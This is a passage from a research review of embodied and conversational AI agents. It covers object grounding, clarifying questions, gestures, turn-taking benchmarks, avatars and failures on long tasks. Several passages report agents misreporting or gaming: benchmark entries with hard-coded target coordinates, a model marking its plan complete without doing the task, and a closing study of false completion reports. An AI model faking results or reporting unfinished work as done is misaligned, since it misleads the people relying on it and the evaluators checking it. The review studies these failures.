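Even with a perfect transcript, an agent may not know what the named object looks like. Wei and colleagues gave players' descriptions to CLIP, a general model that matches text with images, and had it list the five most likely objects in the game. They scored each list on F1, which combines the share of listed objects that were correct with the share of correct objects that were listed. CLIP scored 0.43, or 0.79 after training on images of the game's objects. Matching the descriptions to text labels scored 0.89, and adding images to the labels raised this only to 0.91, so F.A.C.U.L.'s results are weak evidence of how well an agent would recognise the same objects by sight.

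An agent can recognise every object and still misread how they are arranged. *RoboFollow* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and scored their choice of goal separately from how well they carried out the movement. With familiar instructions, the leading model π0.5 scored 99.1% for choice of goal in a scene about spatial relations and 100% in one about object attributes. Its scores dropped sharply when the researchers varied the instructions. The model may therefore have relied more on familiar pairings of sentences and movements than on an understanding of words such as "left".

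A small pilot with a physical robot had a similar result. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new ones, although the two sets of tasks were not closely matched.

Misreading a single preposition can cause a failure. *TESS* (2026), a study of planning in simulated homes, found that other planners sometimes put an object on the stove when told to put it inside. In the candle example, the word "with" similarly determines which object the agent should be holding.

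### When the instruction leaves something out

People rarely describe an object more fully than the listener needs. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can cope with such short instructions. It contains 1,303 pairs of written household instructions, one detailed and one shortened. For each pair, three reviewers had to agree that both versions meant the same thing and were clear in the given room. The agents saw images of a simulated home. The best agent, which used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, succeeded at 49.1% of the tasks with detailed instructions and 39.5% with short ones. It produced no plan at all in 10.3% of cases with detailed instructions and 18.9% with short ones.

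Success varied with the type of detail missing from the instruction. It fell from 35.6% to 19.3% when the instruction left out attributes such as colour, and from 61.9% to 47.7% when it left out where to get the object.

Some of these losses may not come from misunderstandings. In one pair, an instruction to cook a tomato in the microwave was shortened to "cook the tomato". If the success check still requires the microwave, an agent that uses the stove fails even though its reading was reasonable. This problem occurs in other tests. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reviewed 142 failed trials with simulated robots and attributed only 61 to the agent. In some of the others, the check relied on a different reading of an ambiguous instruction from the agent's.

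Other instructions are ambiguous for people too. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) collects examples such as a request for the chair near the table in a room where several chairs match that description. A ranking like F.A.C.U.L.'s always puts one object first, even if two red trucks have almost the same score. Asking the player which truck they mean takes longer but avoids a guess.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained an agent to ask such questions. A user types a request to bring the cup and put it on the coffee table, but the simulated home may contain red, white and green cups in different places. The agent explores using camera images and can ask about an object's attributes, location or size, for example "Is it on the kitchen counter?" A language model that knows which cup the user wants answers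 yes or no. Ready-made skills handle walking and grasping, so clumsy movements do not affect the result.

In new homes, the agent that could ask questions brought the right object 89.8% of the time. Agents trained to do the task without asking questions did little better than chance. But the agent that asked questions asked 2.6 times as many as necessary, and its success rate was only 65.2% when requests needed more questions than the requests in its training did.

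Ramrakhya and colleagues also measured how efficiently the agents asked. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores:

1 / (1 + difference between the relevant questions asked and the minimum needed + irrelevant questions asked)

For example, if a request needs two questions and the agent asks those two plus an irrelevant one, it scores 1 / (1 + 0 + 1), or 0.5. The trained agent averaged 0.63 in new homes. Allowing it more questions raised its success rate, so designers have to decide how many questions a user will put up with.

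The simulated user made the task easier because it always had the answer and gave it clearly. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a text-only study of the same problem, reports this limitation in its own scripted user. It also notes that its models receive a list of candidate objects instead of having to find them.

*OntoPlan* (2026) tested a robot planner on ten ambiguous instructions, first with a fixed automatic reply to its questions and then with replies from a real user. One instruction was to bring "the vase Anna gifted me". The planner asked whether a vase in the living room was the right one, and it succeeded only with the real user's answer. Nothing in the room shows who gave the vase, so better visual perception would not have helped.

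### Pointing and "like this"

Some requests are easier to show than to describe. In *Just Like This*, El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto (2026) built a system for editing a 3D castle in the Unity game engine through speech and hand movements. The system talks but has no body, so it provides evidence only about how to interpret gestures and can't show how an embodied agent acts on them.

A user can say "put a door on this gate, opening like this" while pointing at the gate and moving a hand through an arc to show how the door should open. People do not point at exactly the moment they speak, so the system checks hand movements from 1.5 seconds before the utterance to 1 second after it.

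A program then fits a circle to the path of the hand. The centre of the circle suggests where the hinge should be, and the angle the hand covers suggests how far the door should open. A language model interprets these numbers along with the transcript. If a hand swings through 75 degrees and back again, its net movement is close to zero but its total movement is 150 degrees. The model has to infer that the user wants a door that opens by 75 degrees and closes again. The system then shows a moving preview, which the user can accept or correct.

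Twelve participants used three versions of the system. They watched translucent animations of a door, a flock of birds and a flag, and had about three minutes to recreate each one.

| Input | Tasks participants said they had finished |
|---|---|
| Speech | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| Speech and pointing | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Speech, pointing, two-handed sizes and demonstrated motion | 32 of 36 (89%) |

The difference was largest for the door, which 3 of the 12 participants finished with speech alone and all 12 finished with the full system. Only the overall difference between these two versions was statistically significant. The study can't show how much demonstrating motion and showing sizes each helped, because the researchers added both at once.

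Participants decided when they had finished, so a finished door did not have to match the animation. The researchers also compared the results with the animations on eight properties, such as the type of door and the birds' path. The full system had the highest share of matches on six and tied for the highest on two, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that gestures left people satisfied is therefore stronger than the evidence that the system understood people more accurately.

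The system asked a clarifying question in about 40% of turns in every version. With the full system, 111 of the 119 turns that followed a question included pointing, a size or a demonstrated movement. When one participant asked for a door, the system asked to see how it should open. The participant replied with only a hand movement, and the system proposed double doors. The records do not show how often such replies resolved the problem. Gestures also took effort, and participants rated the physical demand at 23.3 out of 100 with the full system and 2.9 with speech alone.

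### Objects outside the view

An agent cannot follow a pointing finger or find a cup if it is looking the other way. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation* (Lee, Gillet et al., 2026) studies when an agent decides to look, using a physical robot called Jibo. A simulated agent with a limited camera view must make the same decision.

OpenAI's Realtime model or Google's Gemini Live handled the conversation. The model could call tools to keep Jibo looking at a person or object, request a camera image, or scan the room and store the views. Another tool compared a request such as "find the brown jacket" with the stored views and turned Jibo towards the best match.

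The researchers filmed six household conversations with each of four versions of the system, and two annotators rated the 24 videos. Removing the tools for finding and watching objects from the OpenAI version lowered its rating for understanding references to objects from 4.83 to 3.47 out of 5. Removing the tool for watching the person instead lowered it to 4.08. The rating for conversation quality fell much less, from 4.79 to 4.50 in both cases. Without the tools, Jibo could still talk coherently while misunderstanding which object the person meant.

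Even the full systems often failed to look. Jibo kept its gaze on an object in only 19% of the turns in which the annotators thought it should with OpenAI's model, and 17% with Gemini. Both models requested a camera image in about 60% of the turns that needed one, and never when it was unnecessary. Lee and colleagues count a failure to look as an error itself, because the person then has to repair the misunderstanding. Their figures are rough because the two annotators agreed only moderately and often disagreed about whether Jibo should search for an object or keep watching one.

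Ramrakhya and colleagues measured how a limited view of their simulated home affects an agent's success. GPT-4o brought the right object in 96.2% of episodes when it received a full text description of the home, including every object's location. When it had to explore to find the same information, its success rate fell to 61.8%. It still received text, so the drop did not come from misreading images.

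### What the engine state solves

GPT-4o succeeded only 25.2% of the time when it received camera images instead of text. The text version also received worked examples of the task, so vision doesn't explain all of this further drop. Training can make up for much of the drop. The 89.8% agent also worked from images, and its model had only half a billion parameters.

A test that lets agents read the engine state no longer tests vision, because it rules out visual errors. This can make comparisons misleading. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that some agents for simulated robots read the true positions of objects from the simulator, which is impossible on real hardware. RoboDojo's organisers found fixed target coordinates in the prompts of some of the benchmark's top entries.

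Exact positions also don't resolve the other parts of an instruction. With them, the candle agent would have known which candle was on the right, but not that it should hold the pillow. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a complete record helps current models control simulated robots in tasks that involve no conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it had the full engine state and unlimited restarts, and 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, in most cases, no restarts.

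In further tests, restarts helped GPT-6 Astra more than exact object positions did. Restarts helped with steps that required precision, but exact positions alone did not. An agent may have a cup's exact position and still need several attempts to pick it up.

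## Why does it talk at the wrong moment and miss gestures?

A person in the simulated kitchen says "bring me the red cup", looks along the shelf for a second, and adds "no, the small one". If the agent treats the pause as the end of the request, it is already talking or walking when the correction arrives, even though it heard every word correctly.

### How people know when to speak

In conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next averages about 200 milliseconds. People need longer than that to plan what they will say, as Qi and Skantze (2026) point out in *AVCC*, so listeners have to predict when a turn will end. They use the speaker's intonation, grammar, word choice, gaze, and mouth and head movements. For example, "Bring me the red cup", said with a falling voice and a glance at the listener, is probably finished, while "Bring me the" is unfinished however long the silence after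 it.

An agent that waits for silence ignores all of this. Its designers have to decide how much silence ends a turn. If they choose 200 milliseconds, the agent cuts in whenever the person pauses to search for a word. A full second reduces interruptions, but every reply then starts at least a second late. A simple sound detector also can't distinguish a backchannel such as "mm-hm" from the start of a new turn. *TurnBench* (2026), which compares 14 turn-taking systems on sound alone, illustrates a false alarm at a mid-turn pause and another at a backchannel.

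Predicting the end of a turn is hard even for people. Qi and Skantze showed 154 participants clips of podcasts, roundtables and gaming commentary that lasted up to 10 seconds and stopped at a pause, then asked them to pick who would speak next. The same person went on talking after half of the 1,730 pauses, and somebody else took over after the other half. Qi and Skantze tested two specialised prediction models on the same pauses, one of which also received video.

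| | Correct when the speaker went on | Correct when the speaker changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual participants | 63.6% | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Model with sound | 54.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Model with sound and video | 58.7% | 77.0% | 67.9% |

The models beat the average participant, but they predicted a change of speaker too often. An agent that relied on the better model would interrupt at 41% of the pauses where the person had more to say. The even split also makes the models look better than they would on the original recordings, which contained more pauses where the speaker went on until the researchers removed the surplus. If the speaker went on after 70 of 100 pauses, the agent would interrupt about 29 times and miss about 7 chances to speak.

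The participants saw only a few seconds of other people's conversations, so 64% probably understates what someone in the conversation can predict. Adding video raised the models' average by only 1.4 points, but it may help more in groups, where the agent also has to work out who will speak. When participants' votes were tied, the clip often showed three people, and in many of these cases the only clue was that one of them had started to move.

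### When the agent does most of the talking

*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) compared how 78 university students of German conversed in two games of spot-the-difference, one with a classmate and one with OpenAI's speech model gpt-realtime. The players described two versions of a haunted house to each other and looked for ghosts and objects that had moved. The agent had no body or camera, and its software treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn.

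| Learner's behaviour | With a classmate | With gpt-realtime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the session spent speaking | 48% | 37% |
| Number of turns | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Delay before replying | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |

The researchers told gpt-realtime to keep to one or two sentences and give learners time to answer, and they capped the length of its replies. It still took up more of the conversation than the classmates did, and the rapid exchange between classmates became more like two people giving short speeches.

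The silence rule may explain some of this. Scheinberg and colleagues counted gaps of at least 300 milliseconds within a turn as pauses, which is longer than the silence the agent waited for. The agent could therefore interrupt a learner who stopped to remember the gender of a noun. But it can't have cut in at every pause, because learners' turns lasted 10.8 seconds on average with the agent, against 7.7 seconds with a classmate.

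The comparison also mixes several differences. Classmates met in person or on Zoom, so they could use gaze and nods, while the agent had only sound. Classmates also saw the pictures themselves, while the agent received written descriptions that the researchers had checked by hand, because gpt-realtime hallucinated too much when given the images in pilot sessions. The results describe one configuration of one model, in sessions from late 2025, with people speaking a foreign language.

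Learners didn't seem to mind the imbalance much. Of the 55 who completed both surveys, 67% liked talking to the agent, and learners' share of the talking did not predict how satisfied they were. But those who paused more within their own turns were less satisfied.

### What VideoFDB measures

VideoFDB gives agents the camera view that gpt-realtime lacked in the German study. Its 237 clips come from real video calls between 130 English speakers in the United States and Canada. Human annotators chose each clip for one of 11 "conversational dynamics", such as a laugh or a pause for thought, and marked when it began and ended. Half of these events last 2.5 seconds or less, while the median clip lasts 46 seconds.

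| Event | Clips | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause within a turn | 13 | Stay silent |
| Looking away during a pause | 18 | Stay silent |
| Nod or other silent feedback | 34 | Keep talking; as a listener, give such feedback itself |
| Cough, yawn or scratch | 14 | Keep talking |
| Interruption by gesture or expression | 8 | Stop within 1.5 seconds |
| Spoken interruption | 24 | Stop within 1.5 seconds |
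| Handover of the turn | 16 | Start speaking within the marked period |
| Short spoken feedback | 17 | Say something like "mm-hm" without taking the turn |
| Facial expression of emotion | 50 | Respond in a way that fits the emotion |
| Laughter | 30 | Respond warmly, or join in |
| Emotion matching | 13 | Mirror the other person's emotion |

The software plays one side of the call to the agent in real time and records what the agent does in place of the original partner. For agents that produce only speech, a model judge scores fluency, the timing of the reply relative to the event, and whether the content fits what the person's face or body expressed, each from 0 to 5. The judge works from transcripts, timings and written descriptions of the video. For agents with an animated face, it also scores how well the agent's emotion matches the person's, and the agent's own nods, smiles and other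 signals.

A separate measure, takeover-rate alignment, uses fixed rules to check whether the agent took, held or gave up the turn as expected. For example, if the person pauses to think, the agent passes if it speaks for no more than a second during the pause or gives only backchannels. If the person nods while the agent is talking, the agent must keep talking for at least half of the marked period. This rule is lenient, since an agent that had barely been speaking before the nod passes automatically.

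### How far the agents were from people

The judge scored the original human partners the same way it scored the agents. Mazumdar and colleagues ran each agent once with sound and video and once with sound alone. The timing figures below are from the runs with video.

| Partner | Overall, with video | Overall, sound only | Turn taken, held or yielded as expected | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
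| Human | 4.20 | – | 90% | 1,400 ms |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 73% | 720 ms |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.17 | 3.17 | 72% | 3,160 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 2.84 | 3.03 | 66% | 1,720 ms |
| gpt-realtime | 2.75 | 2.97 | 72% | 5,400 ms |
| gpt-realtime-mini | 2.73 | 2.88 | 66% | 5,320 ms |
| VITA-1.5 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 58% | 400 ms |
| Mini-Omni2 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 64% | 3,080 ms |

An agent can respond quickly and still speak at the wrong moment. VITA-1.5 had the shortest latency but the worst record of taking and yielding turns. It scored 0 out of 5 for handling pauses, the score for an agent that cuts in immediately and takes the turn. The human partners scored 5, although their median latency was almost twice that of MiniCPM-o 4.5. The latency column combines different delays, such as how long an agent takes to start after a handover and how long it keeps talking after an interruption,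 so a lower number isn't always better.

The agents did best when the correct response was to do nothing. When the person coughed or scratched, three of the seven agents scored a perfect 5 with video, and five did without video. An agent that can't see a person scratching will also keep talking, so a high score here is weak evidence of perception. When the person interrupts with a gesture or expression, the agent has to notice it to respond. Gemini 3.1 stopped talking in time in 40% of these cases with video and 60% without, and Gemini 2.5 did so in 20% with or without video. These percentages are very rough because there were only eight such clips.

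The human score probably overstates the gap somewhat. The people in the recordings were reacting to their original partners, who knew what they had just said and why. An agent gets a short written summary of the conversation and an instruction to start talking. Mazumdar and colleagues found that the instruction did not always stop agents from opening with a greeting. An agent that greets somebody in the middle of a story deserves a low score, but in a normal call it would not have to join the conversation partway through.

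VideoFDB's clips show video calls, not shared virtual worlds. Both people face their cameras throughout, and nobody carries a cup or walks out of view. In a game, a player may stop talking because they are aiming or opening a door, and that pause may call for a different response than a pause in a call. An agent in a simulator could read another character's head movements from the engine state without a camera, but a player's real nod or frown doesn't reach the game unless the equipment captures it. VideoFDB is therefore good evidence about on-screen characters that watch the user through a webcam, but only suggestive about a teammate in PUBG.

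### Why the video did not help

Six of the seven agents scored lower overall with video than without it, and Gemini 2.5 scored the same. Some of the drops were tiny, such as 0.04 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5, but adding video should have clearly raised the scores.

One cause is the low frame rate of the video the agents receive. Most of the tested models received one frame a second, while many of the signals last no more than a second or two. At that rate, a half-second nod has a 50% chance of falling between frames. A single frame that does catch it shows only a slightly lowered head, which could just as easily belong to someone looking at their keyboard. The agent needs at least two well-timed frames to detect the movement. The same models receive sound in fine detail, so they are much better able to detect a sigh than a raised finger.

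Raising the frame rate did not solve the problem. Mazumdar and colleagues tested MiniCPM-o 4.5, the only model whose rate they could change, at one to ten frames a second. Its scores peaked at two frames a second and then fell, with fluency dropping from 3.55 to 2.33 and the speech becoming more incoherent. The researchers suspect that the extra images leave the model less attention for the sound. The model's developers had trained it at one to five frames a second, so unfamiliar input may also explain some of the decline at eight and ten.

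Some models described the video instead of responding to the person in it. Mini-Omni2 described the scene in 87% of clips, but returned to ordinary conversation when the video was off. A person who laughed and waited for a reaction might instead hear a description of their headset. gpt-realtime sometimes did this more mildly, opening with phrases such as "I can see you're". VITA-1.5 often said that it was a computer program and could not see or hear. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that current models use vision mainly to answer explicit questions about an image and seldom combine it with what the person is saying.

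gpt-realtime-mini had the opposite problem. Its replies with video were paraphrases of its replies without video, and the timing hardly changed either. For practical purposes it was an audio agent with an unused camera, although a user who saw the camera light would reasonably expect it to notice a shrug.

Video has some benefits that the averages don't show. When the person's face showed an emotion, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 3.00 with video and 1.67 without it. Its replies also fitted the visual events better overall (3.63 with video, 3.10 without), and both Gemini models improved slightly on this measure. With video, the content of these models' replies improved, but their fluency and timing got worse.

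### Faces that move only when the agent speaks

An on-screen character also has to send signals. At the time of the study, Mazumdar and colleagues knew of no publicly available full-duplex agent that took in and produced both sound and video, so they combined Gemini 2.5 with two commercial avatar services, Anam and Keyframe, which turn speech into a moving face.

| | Human | Gemini 2.5 with Anam | Gemini 2.5 with Keyframe |
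|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.42 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| Match with the user's emotion | 4.14 | 3.21 | 2.60 |
| Appropriate nods, smiles and other signals | 3.18 | 1.71 | 1.13 |
| Overall | 3.92 | 2.80 | 2.39 |
| Turn taken, held or yielded as expected | 78% | 44% | 31% |
| Median latency | 900 ms | 2,840 ms | 3,520 ms |

The scores for signals are low because the avatar service calculates lip, face and head movements from Gemini's speech. While the user is talking, Gemini is silent, so the service has nothing from which to calculate a nod. Even if Gemini has detected that the story is sad, the face can't show it until Gemini starts to speak. The face may blink and sway in the meantime, but not in response to the user.

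In the clips that called for a brief "mm-hm", the human partners passed the timing check 69% of the time, while both avatars failed every time. When it was their turn to speak, the avatars took almost 7 seconds to begin, compared with 0.64 seconds for people. A faster avatar service would shorten that wait, but it would still have nothing to animate during the user's turn.

Rea, from 1999, understood far less language than Gemini but did not have this weakness, because its separate reaction module connected listening directly to nodding.

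People averaged only 1.75 out of 5 for silent feedback, such as nods, and the avatars scored 0. The human score may be low because much of this feedback is too slight to appear in the judge's descriptions.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Companies have released newer live models since VideoFDB came out in May 2026. *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested some of them in October with 525 audio and video samples, some of which contain generated video. In one task, the agent has to speak up when it sees somebody make a mistake in a procedure such as cooking. In others, it has to count repeated movements, adapt its answer when the user interrupts with a correction, or work out from gaze and context whether a remark is addressed to it. Each moment that calls for a reply has a time window, and a reply outside it counts as early or late.

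OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 did best, giving 53.8% of the required replies inside the window, averaged over the six tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni reached 41.4% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 40.6%. All three had an average latency below a second, but that average excludes missed replies, which have no latency. An agent that answers half of the remarks instantly and ignores the rest will therefore have a very low average latency.

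GPT-Realtime-2.1 replied in time to every visible mistake, but to only 20% of the risks that emerged gradually from what somebody was saying. When it had to recognise that a remark was meant for it, it replied in time in 41.9% of cases. It replied in time to 56.5% of corrections made while it was speaking, and only 37.8% of its replies in that task had the right content. A person who adds "no, the small one" while the agent is confirming an order would often get the wrong cup, or an answer to the original request.

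These percentages count only the moments when the agent should speak, so an agent that also talked through every silence would not score any lower. *DIVE* has no human scores, so it can't show how close 53.8% is to human performance.

*UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a preview published in November, looks at avatars. It uses 216 selected clips in which a person implies a need without stating it, and records which words, tones of voice, expressions and gestures point to that need. One speaker says that he has quit his regular job and that "now I'm dead". The avatar from the company Tavus asked whether he meant this literally and missed his distress.

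The researchers collected replies from nine avatar systems. Five were commercial products, including Tavus and Emma, a character that Nuance Labs introduced in November 2026. The four open-source systems all used the model Qwen3-Omni to write their replies, so they differed mainly in their animated faces. An AI model scored every reply from −3 to +3, once for quality and once for how well it met the need behind each type of cue.

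An avatar can evidently look convincing while its reply misses what the user's face expressed. All nine systems scored above zero for quality (1.01 to 2.03) but below zero for their response to each type of visible cue (facial expressions, gaze, head movements and gestures). Emma had the most human-like visible behaviour of the nine but scored between −0.08 and −0.15 on these cues.

The negative scores are small, between −0.02 and −0.35. A score of zero means an ordinary reply that suits the cue when nothing special is required, so the typical reply was only slightly off. Scores for the purpose of the user's words, such as asking a question or sharing an experience, were positive for eight of the nine systems and reached 1.24 for Tavus. Purpose and gaze were each relevant in 214 clips, so a different choice of clips can't explain the contrast. But the scores don't prove that the systems failed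 to detect the gaze, because users often expressed the same need through words and gaze, and one spoken reply had to answer both.

*UUBench* can't show whether the gap in VideoFDB has narrowed. Its avatars replied after the clip had ended, so they couldn't interrupt or nod while listening, and Pan and colleagues leave turn-taking to future work. They include no human replies for comparison and have not yet checked their judge against human ratings. A fair comparison would require running the newer models on VideoFDB's clips alongside its human partners. For now, *DIVE* supports only the narrower conclusion that live models in late 2026 still often miss the right moment to speak.

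### Generating speech and movement together

If an avatar can't nod because its face depends on finished speech, one remedy is to generate speech and movement in the same model. *ViBES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent with a complete 3D body. It keeps GLM-4-Voice, a model that takes in and produces speech, unchanged and adds two much smaller networks alongside it, one for the face and one for the body and hands.

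In ViBES, each small network receives the speech model's internal representation of the conversation at every layer, and a shared clock of 25 steps a second keeps voice and movement together. The body's movements can therefore depend on the meaning of the request as well as the sound of the answer. If a user asks the agent to step back and wave, an avatar that receives only the spoken reply "sure" lacks the information that it should wave. ViBES can produce the reply and the wave together.

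Zhang and colleagues tested this with 4,921 questions. For each question, an automatic matcher had to pick a fitting movement from a mixed batch. Only the exact movement counted for a request such as "wave your right hand", but any conversational gesture in the batch counted for an open question such as what happiness means to the agent.

| Source of the movements | Specific requests | Open questions | Combined |
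|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human motion | 0.546 | 0.999 | 0.712 |
| ViBES | 0.308 | 0.745 | 0.467 |
| Best earlier system in each column | 0.180 | 0.744 | 0.323 |

Nearly all of the large apparent improvement in the combined score comes from the specific requests. On open questions, ViBES was level with SynTalker, an earlier system that generates gestures from speech. Half of each batch was conversational gestures, so a random choice would have scored about 0.5. The 0.323 is also doubtful, because that system's scores in the other two columns work out at about 0.24.

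The comparison also favoured ViBES on specific requests because it received the question, while the earlier gesture systems received only the sound of the answer, which may not mention waving. The result supports giving the body access to the whole conversation, but it doesn't show that ViBES is better at gesturing. On a standard test of gestures that accompany speech, where the systems had the same input, its lead was very small. Its distance from real gestures was 5.257, compared with 5.301 for the best earlier system.

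ViBES also does not solve the listening problem. About 1,000 hours of its training data came from YouTube interviews, podcasts and talk shows, and the researchers kept only segments where the visible person was speaking. They merged very short utterances such as "yep" and "ok" into neighbouring segments. This removed many of the moments when one person nods or murmurs while another talks. The agent also cannot see the user, so it could not respond to a frown even if its training had included more listeners.

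## Why does it lose track of a task or stop too early?

Suppose the person in the simulated kitchen sends the agent on a longer errand: "Find Anna, ask which cup she wants, then come back and tell me." Each step is simple, but the agent now needs facts that no single camera image shows. It has to remember the goal and any change to it, such as "ask Ben instead". It needs a record of what it has done, or it may question Anna twice. It also has to remember who sent it, so that it tells that person and not whoever is nearest, and whether it has delivered the answer yet. An agent with a short context window may lose some of these facts, but agents also fail to use facts that are still in their history.

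Small chances of failure add up over a long task. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), five leading models controlled a simulated robot through a series of goals, without conversation. All five reached the first goal in seven or eight of ten episodes. If every goal had a 75% chance of success, about four episodes in ten would get through the third (0.75³). Two models reached the third goal four times, but OpenAI's Astra reached it seven times, another model once and Anthropic's Fable never. An agent's success rate on the first goal is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate on the third.

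### One errand, four outcomes

*TARSphere* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested errands like Anna's with simulated people. Eight models took turns controlling a humanoid robot in a physics simulator of homes and commercial spaces. They received camera images, laser distance readings, messages and feedback on the robot's movements, and could make up to 100 decisions per episode. When the robot asked a character something, a language model matched the question to a topic the character was allowed to discuss and returned a reply written for that episode. The robot had to be close enough to see the person it asked, and it missed anything said out of hearing range.

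Some of the tasks are fetch-and-deliver errands, and the rest are navigate-and-report errands. In one of the latter, the robot had to plan, find a shopper, get an answer, find the person waiting for it and deliver the report. Xu and colleagues compared how four models handled it:

- Gemini 3.8 Flash completed all five stages.
- Claude Sonnet 5 got the answer from the shopper, then ran out of decisions while trying to recover from a problem.
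- Gemma 4 31B kept addressing the wrong person.
- Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, a model specialised for embodied tasks, marked its plan complete without having obtained or reported an answer.

The last three all count as failures, although Claude's run was much closer to success. Xu and colleagues therefore also report progress, the average score over the five stages. A run with a good plan that gets the answer but never delivers it scores about 60% for progress and zero for success.

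One errand isn't enough to rank the models. Gemini succeeded in only 40.6% of all navigate-and-report episodes, Claude in 16.9%, Gemma in 13.4% and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 in none.

### When the task changes midway

TARSphere includes variants of each basic errand to show what makes it harder. In one, something blocks the way or a person is temporarily unavailable, but the goal stays the same. In another, somebody changes the task while the robot is carrying it out, for example by naming a different recipient.

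Gemini succeeded in 18 of 30 basic navigate-and-report episodes and 18 of 30 with a disruption, but in only 5 of 30 when the task changed. GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.7 Plus each fell from 7 successes to none when the task changed. Task changes lowered success less in fetch-and-deliver tasks, where Gemini went from 18 successes to 14.

Xu and colleagues tested whether changed tasks are harder just because the robot has to walk and grasp more. On a separate set of fetch-and-deliver tasks, they helped Gemini with movement, grasping, locating objects and mapping. Success rose from 60.0% to 66.7% on the basic tasks and from 46.7% to 53.3% on the changed ones, so the gap stayed at 13.3 points. That gap is only four tasks, since each condition had 30, but the result suggests that improving these abilities would not close it.

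An agent can also miss a change to its task because it never received the new instruction. For example, the robot may be out of earshot when Anna's friend calls out "ask Ben instead." TARSphere separately tracks whether the message arrived, whether the model revised its goal and whether the robot completed the new task. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026), which tests robot manipulation rather than conversation, makes a similar distinction. It changes the instruction once the robot reaches a certain point, such as grasping an object. If the robot never gets there, the benchmark records the change as "not delivered", so that a failed grasp isn't mistaken for a failure to follow the new instruction.

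An interruption can also add a task without cancelling the first. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies navigation agents that have to carry out an inserted task and then resume the original one. The agent can't replay its old plan because it finishes the inserted task in a different place.

### Where a run failed and why it failed

Xu and colleagues analysed 2,535 failed runs. For each, they recorded the first unmet outcome, which is the earliest of the five stages that the agent did not complete, and the mechanism, which is the reason it failed there. For example, two runs may both fail to get the shopper's answer, one because the robot questioned the wrong person and the other because the model issued commands that the robot's software could not use. Better memory for people might prevent the first failure but not the second.

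The most common cause of failure differed between models. Errors in using the robot's tools accounted for 52.9% of Qwen3.7 Plus's failures. Errors about the state of the task accounted for 48.9% of failures for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.1% for Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0.

These percentages are less certain than the success rates because an AI model helped label each run with one main mechanism, based on recordings. Xu and colleagues describe human checks of the scores for plans and reports, but not of these labels.

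Studies of text-based agents show how hard such labelling is. A mistake can go unnoticed until much later, and according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), later steps often look worse than the one that caused the failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a plain model judge found the decisive step in only 2% to 4% of failures, and a specialised method found it in 28% to 31%. The judges were older models, and finding the exact step is harder than naming a general mechanism. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), their agreement before discussion was 0.72 on which part of a system was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

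Changing one part of a system and running it again gives stronger evidence about causes than labelling a recording does.

### Early stops and exhausted budgets

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 870 household tasks in two simulators. Every model uses the same rule-based program to carry out skills such as walking to an object or opening a door, so differences in motor control can't explain the results. The model chooses the skills and decides when to stop. After each skill runs, the model receives images and a message that the skill has finished, even if it failed.

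Communication with the agent is limited to a written instruction, scripted questions about its situation and, in one type of task, an extra instruction partway through. Many instructions leave the agent to find something out, such as which dishes are dirty when it is told to "clean the dishware that needs cleaning". The agent can make up to 24 to 48 calls, depending on the length of the task, plus extra calls for recovery where the test makes an action fail.

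The best of ten models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 42.1% of the tasks, compared with 95.4% for people using the same interface. Depending on the model, 30.0% to 55.2% of failed episodes ended because the model stopped too early, and the rest ended because it ran out of budget. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest share of early stops and ran out of budget in 70.0% of its failures.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues helps explain why agents stop too early. When all the images were replaced with black ones, GPT-6 Astra still carried out 41.5% of the actions in a reference solution, down from 70.5%, but its success rate fell to 6.1%. An agent can infer much of a cleaning routine from the instruction, but it has to look to find out whether a second plate is dirty or the tap is still running. If it stops after the usual routine, it will miss the second plate or the running tap.

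Agents that ran out of calls often wasted some of them. About a third of failed episodes contained at least three identical calls in a row. Between 33% and 48% of the repeated calls, depending on the model, requested something the agent had already achieved. Some agents also kept going after completing the task, and a few then undid their work. Stopping as soon as the task was complete would have raised success rates by 9.0 to 11.7 points.

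### False reports of completion

A person in another room depends on what the agent reports. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored completing a task separately from reporting it correctly. Its agents worked alone in simulated houses. They saw only camera images, received no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to end each episode with a report such as "success" or "off".

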